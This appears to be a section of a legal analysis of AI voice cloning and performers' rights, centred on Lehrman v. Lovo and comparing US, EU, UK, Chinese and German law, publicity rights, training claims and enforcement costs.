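The most informative American case is *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, brought by Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two New York voice actors who took jobs through the freelancing site Fiverr. The federal judge, Oetken (2025), sets out their account. In October 2019, a user called "tomlsg" asked Sage to record what he described as test scripts for radio adverts. He said nobody outside the company would hear them. When Sage asked whether he would broadcast them, he repeated this, and she received $400. The actors say he was Tom Lee, a co-founder of the voice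 company Lovo.

In May 2020, another anonymous user offered Lehrman work on recordings for "research purposes". At Lehrman's request, the user guaranteed that the recordings would not be used for anything else. Lehrman received $1,200. Lovo's lawyers later identified the user as an employee.

Lovo sold subscriptions to Genny, a speech generator. It offered customers a clone of Lehrman as "Kyle Snow" and a clone of Sage as "Sally Coleman", and it played Sage's real recording beside her clone in a pitch to investors. The actors discovered this in July 2023, when they heard Lehrman's clone narrating part of a podcast. Lovo replied to their lawyers that its use was "fully permissioned", that the two voices sold poorly and that it had removed them. The actors dispute this and say that Kyle Snow was the software's default voice and that customers may have used it in hundreds of thousands of projects.

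They sued in May 2024, for themselves and for a proposed class of other voice actors. Lovo asked the judge to dismiss the case, and he ruled on July 10, 2025. At that stage a judge assumes the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the ruling doesn't establish that Lovo did any of this.

| Claim | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
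| **Breach of contract** | Can proceed | The messages covered the recordings, the price and the limits on use |
| **New York's law on commercial use of a voice** | Can proceed | It covers a recognisable clone, even under an invented name |
| **New York consumer protection** | Can proceed | Lovo promised customers commercial rights that it may not have had |
| **Copyright: Sage's recording in the investor pitch** | Can proceed | Lovo played part of the real recording |
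| **Copyright: training** | Dismissed, but the actors could amend it | The complaint did not explain how training works |
| **Copyright: the clones' speech, and customers' use of it** | Dismissed | New speech imitates the recordings without copying them |
| **Trademark law: false association** | Dismissed | The actors had not shown that their voices work as brands |
| **Trademark law: false advertising** | Dismissed | Lovo described its clones as clones, and this law does not cover false claims about licences |
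| **Fraud** | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and named no loss that the actors could recover |
| **Unjust enrichment, conversion and unfair competition** | Dismissed | New York's law on voices replaces these claims |

The contract ruling may help many freelancers. Lovo argued that chat messages from anonymous accounts could not bind it. Oetken held that a username can serve as a signature if the sender intended to make a deal. Fiverr's standard terms gave buyers of voice work fairly broad rights, but buyers had to pay extra to use the work in adverts, and Lovo had not. The actors' questions before delivery probably helped them most, because the answers may have narrowed those terms further.

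The consumer protection ruling gives Lovo's customers a reason to care about performers' consent. A customer who used the Kyle Snow voice in a New York advert could also be liable to Lehrman, so the subscription was worth less than Lovo had promised.

The actors filed a new complaint on July 31, 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a website that tracks AI copyright cases. Lovo again asked Judge Oetken to dismiss the training claim, and he scheduled a hearing for June 16, 2026. Lovo then filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets to pay its creditors. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Oetken stayed the case on May 28. The actors have a useful ruling on New York law but no verdict, damages or decision on training.

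### Training

A developer has to copy recordings to train a model on them, so copyright can apply to training even though it doesn't protect the voice itself. Oetken dismissed the original training claim because the actors had said only that Lovo "used" their voices, but he thought the problem might be easy to fix. According to MLex's *Lovo moves to dismiss amended US infringement claims from voice actors* (2025), Lovo argued that the new complaint didn't fix it, because it described AI models in general without showing that Lovo used those models or that they duplicated any sounds. Performers can rarely prove such details before the judge orders the company to hand over documents.

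Even if a developer copied the recordings, it can argue fair use. American judges disagreed about this in 2025, when three decisions took three different approaches, as Donoho (2025), in *Gen AI Class Action Key Decisions and Trends in 2025*, reports. The best-known rulings concern text:

- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge held that training Claude on lawfully acquired books was fair use. Keeping a library of pirated books was not.
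- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge also ruled for the developer, but only because the authors had too little evidence of harm. He thought that a model which floods the market with competing works would often fail the fair use test.
- In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, the judge rejected fair use for a legal research tool that competed with the owner of the material.

Anthropic settled the *Bartz* case for $1.5 billion. The National Law Review reports that a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026, and that the settlement covers about 482,000 works, or about $3,100 per work before legal fees. The case depended on the copies being pirated, so the payment doesn't set a price for training on a lawfully bought audiobook.

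The *Kadrey* judge's reasoning is the closest that copyright comes to addressing displacement. A narrator could argue that a model trained on audiobooks is replacing the market for audiobooks, even if its voices don't sound like any particular person. The actors' October 2025 brief in *Lehrman et al v. Lovo Inc* (2025) includes a section on how Lovo affected the market for their recordings. But market harm counts only as a reason to reject fair use, and only the copyright owner can sue, which excludes actors who sold the copyright or who only lost jobs to the model.

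The owner may also license the recordings and keep the money. The American Federation of Musicians is suing Universal and Warner for licensing recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them, according to Law360's *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*. The federation's claim rests on a union contract, so a non-union narrator whose publisher did the same would probably have no comparable claim.

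More lawsuits over AI training are under way. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) counted 113 copyright suits by May 23. The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) reports suits accusing the companies of collecting people's recordings without consent. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reports that audiobook narrators are among those suing Google and Meta, and that both companies have asked judges to dismiss the cases.

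Claims under biometric privacy law do not depend on who owns the recording. Illinois requires a company to get a written release before it collects someone's voiceprint, and people can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally. A performer would still have to show that training extracted a voiceprint. The IAPP notes that Washington's equivalent law excludes audio recordings.

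In the European Union, developers may copy publicly accessible works for data mining unless the rights holder has opted out. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies separately, because a recording that identifies its speaker is personal data. The speaker can ask what data a company holds, object to its use and in some cases have it deleted. But the company does not always need consent, because it may claim a "legitimate interest" in training. The GDPR therefore gives a narrator more control over training than American publicity law does, but it does not entitle the narrator to a fee.

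British law gives performers limited protection. They have a right to authorise copies of their recorded performances, and the exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research. Both rules would help a narrator whose contract had not already given those rights to the client. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), Getty dropped its claim about the training of an image model for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain. The High Court then held that a model which stores no copies of its training pictures is not an "infringing copy". On that reasoning, a company could train a speech model abroad and sell it to British clients.

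### Making a clone

The right of publicity usually applies when someone uses a clone commercially. A company that makes a clone and never releases it may break a contract or a data protection law without violating this right. New York's version, in sections 50 and 51 of its Civil Rights Law, requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's voice for advertising or trade.

Lovo argued that this law doesn't cover clones of living people, because the state had passed a separate rule in 2021 for digital replicas of the dead. Oetken rejected this argument because New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image could count as a portrait, so lawmakers had no need to mention living people again. He saw no reason to treat a voice more narrowly.

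He also addressed the law's one-year time limit, which normally runs from first publication. Lovo had released the clones well over a year before the actors sued. But unlike an old photograph, a clone keeps producing new speech, and each new publication may restart the one-year period. Without this reasoning, many performers would lose their claims before hearing their own clones.

The Beijing Internet Court reached a similar result in April 2024, in the case of a dubbing artist surnamed Yin. A media company had hired Yin to make recordings and owned the copyright in them. It gave the audio to a software company, which used one recording to build a text-to-speech product. Yin found the resulting voice in an app.

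The court held that permission to use the recordings did not include permission to create an AI version of the voice. China's Civil Code protects voices separately, and the court extended that protection to a synthetic voice if listeners can link it to a particular person. It ordered the media company and the software company to pay Yin 250,000 yuan (roughly $35,000), and the app's operator and the software company to apologise. The operator and two resellers owed no damages because they were not at fault. The ruling is the most useful precedent for performers who no longer own their recordings, although it does not bind courts outside China.

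The American case *Standing v. TikTok* began with similar facts but settled without a ruling, so other performers can't cite it as precedent. Bev Standing, a Canadian voice actor, had made recordings for a Chinese research institute, which she understood were for translation. She then heard her voice in TikTok's text-to-speech feature, where users could make it read anything, including obscenities. She sued TikTok's owner in May 2021, TikTok changed the voice, and the two sides settled in September on confidential terms.

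Several American states now regulate the contract that permits a clone. California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, makes a clause unenforceable if it meets three conditions:

- It allows a digital replica to do work that the performer would otherwise have done in person.
- It lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses.
- Neither a lawyer nor a union represented the performer in the deal.

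Illinois and New York have passed similar laws. They would help a narrator who signed a vague clause without representation, but a specific clause remains valid even if its terms are harsh and the pay is low. The law also does not protect other performers whom a clone replaces.

### Publishing generated speech

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, expressly covers simulations of a person's voice. People can sue anyone who knowingly publishes one without authorisation, as well as companies that distribute software whose primary purpose is to make unauthorised copies of particular people's voices or likenesses. A general cloning service could argue that its primary purpose is to let customers clone their own voices. The Act exempts news, criticism and parody to the extent the US Constitution protects them.

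American courts protected singers against human imitators long before AI voice cloning. In 1988, a federal appeals court ruled for Bette Midler after Ford's advertising agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. The ruling covered deliberate imitation of a distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product. Lehrman and Sage are successful, but few consumers would know their names.

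The actors tried trademark law instead, which protects signs that tell buyers where a product comes from. Oetken found that they mostly sell their voices as a product, so the voices did not serve as a brand. He compared the case to an earlier one in which Babe Ruth's daughters could not use trademark law to stop a publisher from putting their father's photograph in a baseball calendar. He also worried that if trademark law protected Sage's voice, she could sue a newcomer who naturally sounded like her, because the law does not require intent.

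Radio presenter David Greene's case against Google may show how courts handle this. Greene, a former NPR host, says that a male voice in NotebookLM, Google's research tool, copies his. Google says it paid a professional actor for the voice. In October 2026, a California judge let the case continue (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). The judge decided only that Greene could have a valid claim if his account of the facts is true. If Google's explanation is true, a broad ruling for Greene could take work from another performer. Voice-matching software is too unreliable to settle on its own whether the voice copies Greene's.

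Musicians are testing whether users' prompts can breach the right of publicity. Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports that the songwriter Jason Isbell and others accuse the music generator Suno of exploiting their identities. According to the newsletter *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), users can type in an artist's name and get songs that evoke that artist, and the judge has allowed the case to proceed. A ruling for the musicians would help voice actors whose names or characters appear in prompts.

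Berlin's regional court ruled in August 2025 for Manfred Lehmann, who dubs Bruce Willis in German. A YouTuber had used an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice in two political videos that also promoted the YouTuber's online shop. The court held that the general right of personality covers a voice and that an AI imitation can breach it just as a human one can. Buying the synthetic voice from a software company did not excuse the YouTuber, because Lehmann had not consented. The court also rejected satire as a defence, because the videos were not about Lehmann and used his voice to attract customers. It awarded him €4,000, its estimate of what a licence would have cost, plus some legal costs.

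The normal fee is a sensible measure of the performer's loss but a weak deterrent, because someone who copies a voice and pays only that fee when caught is no worse off than someone who asked first.

In the United States, the NO FAKES Act, which would create a nationwide right over digital replicas, remains stalled in the Senate. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

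Denmark's government took a similar approach in a 2025 draft amendment to its Copyright Act. If someone published a realistic digital imitation of a person's voice or appearance without consent, that person could demand its removal, and the right would last until 50 years after death. Performers would have a separate right against imitations of their performances. The draft was due to take effect on March 31, 2026. The draft covers the publication of imitations, so a developer could still train on a Danish narrator's recordings without breaching it.

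Under EU AI Act rules that began to apply in August 2026, people who publish deepfake audio must disclose that it is artificial, but they need not name the performer. The requirements are lighter for art and satire. The Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to respect copyright opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data, though a small speech model may not qualify as general-purpose.

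New York has the most direct rule on generic performers. Since June 2026, advertisers must disclose when an advert uses a "synthetic performer" that is not recognisable as any real person. But the law exempts audio adverts, so it does not help actors who record radio commercials.

### The British actors' open letter

Britain has no general right of publicity. A performer can sue for "passing off", which the IAPP says requires proof of a reputation, a misrepresentation that misleads the public, and harm. A famous actor whose voice is cloned for a fake endorsement would find this much easier to prove than a narrator whose voice is cloned for an honestly labelled audiobook. Even fame may not be enough. In 1959, the film actor Alastair Sim failed to get a temporary order against Heinz over baked-bean adverts in which another actor imitated his voice.

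On November 30, 2026, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet, Olivia Colman and thousands of others asked Culture Secretary Lisa Nandy for "personality rights" in a letter organised by the performers' union Equity. The A.V. Club's *British stars unite to protest AI thievery of their likenesses* (2026) reports 5,000 signatories, while Bryant (2026), in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government*, reports more than 6,000. The signatories want everyone, including politicians and the public, to have rights over their voice, mannerisms, movements and likeness, and to be able to stop "malicious digital replicas".

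Passing off, performers' rights and data protection all cover some cases of voice cloning, so the letter exaggerates when it claims that "there are no protections in place", as quoted in Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026). Megaphone UK's *Protect Performers*, a petition for the same rights, more accurately complains that enforcement of copyright law and the GDPR is "completely lacking".

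The signatories also accuse AI companies of "industrial-scale theft of artistic works" to train their models, according to The News International's *Why are British actors angry over AI companies?* (2026). Personality rights would not stop such training, because they concern imitation. The word "malicious" could also limit the new right, since a publisher who clones a narrator to save money means no harm.

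Nandy had already promised to "tackle abusive and non-consensual images", a pledge that Equity (2026) cited when it called for personality rights. A law limited to abusive images would not cover voices.

### Which of the three Cs each law enforces

| Law and status in December 2026 | The three Cs | Training | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US copyright**, in force | Consent and compensation, for whoever owns the recording | Possibly, depending on fair use | Only as evidence against fair use |
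| **New York Civil Rights Law**, in force | Consent, and compensation through damages | No | No |
| **Tennessee's ELVIS Act**, in force | Consent, and compensation through damages | No | No |
| **California's AB 2602**, in force | Informed consent | No | Only by the performer's own replica |
| **NO FAKES Act**, a bill stalled in the Senate | Consent, and compensation through damages | No | No |
| **EU GDPR**, in force | Consent in some cases, and some control | Yes | No |
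| **EU AI Act**, applying in stages | Disclosure, but no credit to the performer | Partly, through opt-outs and summaries | No |
| **Denmark's amendment**, drafted in 2025 | Consent | No | No |
| **UK passing off and performers' rights**, in force | Some consent, and credit on real recordings | Possibly, for copying in Britain | No |

Courts and statutes barely protect credit. British law gives performers a right to be named on sound recordings of their performances if they assert it, but speech from a clone is not a recording of a performance. A narrator could therefore insist on a credit for reading a book but would have no right to one when a clone of their voice reads the sequel.

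### What it costs to enforce a right

Filing a lawsuit in an American federal court costs $405, and registering a recording for copyright costs $45 to $65. Lawyers cost far more. If a case took 150 hours at $400 an hour, the bill would be $60,000, or 50 times what Lovo paid Lehrman. In the United States, each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins.

In a copyright case, a court can order the loser to pay the winner's legal fees and can award statutory damages without proof of loss, but generally only if the owner registered the recording before the infringement began. Oetken notes that Lehrman and Sage got their registrations after suing. Few actors would register every audition and small job in case someone cloned their voice years later.

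Some lawyers work for a share of the damages instead, often a third. A third of a $5,000 award is about $1,670, which pays for roughly four hours of work, so few would accept the case. A class action can make small claims worthwhile by combining them, but the company must still have enough money to pay. Bloomberg Law reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. If 1,000 actors shared the difference equally, each would get about $227 before legal fees and bankruptcy costs.

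Performers can pursue some claims more cheaply. The US Copyright Claims Board charges $100 in total and can award up to $30,000, but it handles only copyright, and the other side can refuse to take part. The board might have suited Sage's claim over her real recording, though not her claim over the clone. England's Intellectual Property Enterprise Court has a small claims track for copyright and passing off cases worth up to £10,000. A complaint to a European data protection authority is free, but the authority cannot award compensation, so a performer who wants it must go to court.

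Performers also have to find out who made the clone before they can use any of these procedures. Lehrman and Sage could trace their clones because the podcast's producers named the software and Lovo admitted where the recordings came from. Even so, almost three years passed between their discovery and the bankruptcy that stopped their case. Many more of these claims would be worth bringing if a law set a minimum payment for each unauthorised clone and required losing companies to cover the performer's legal costs.
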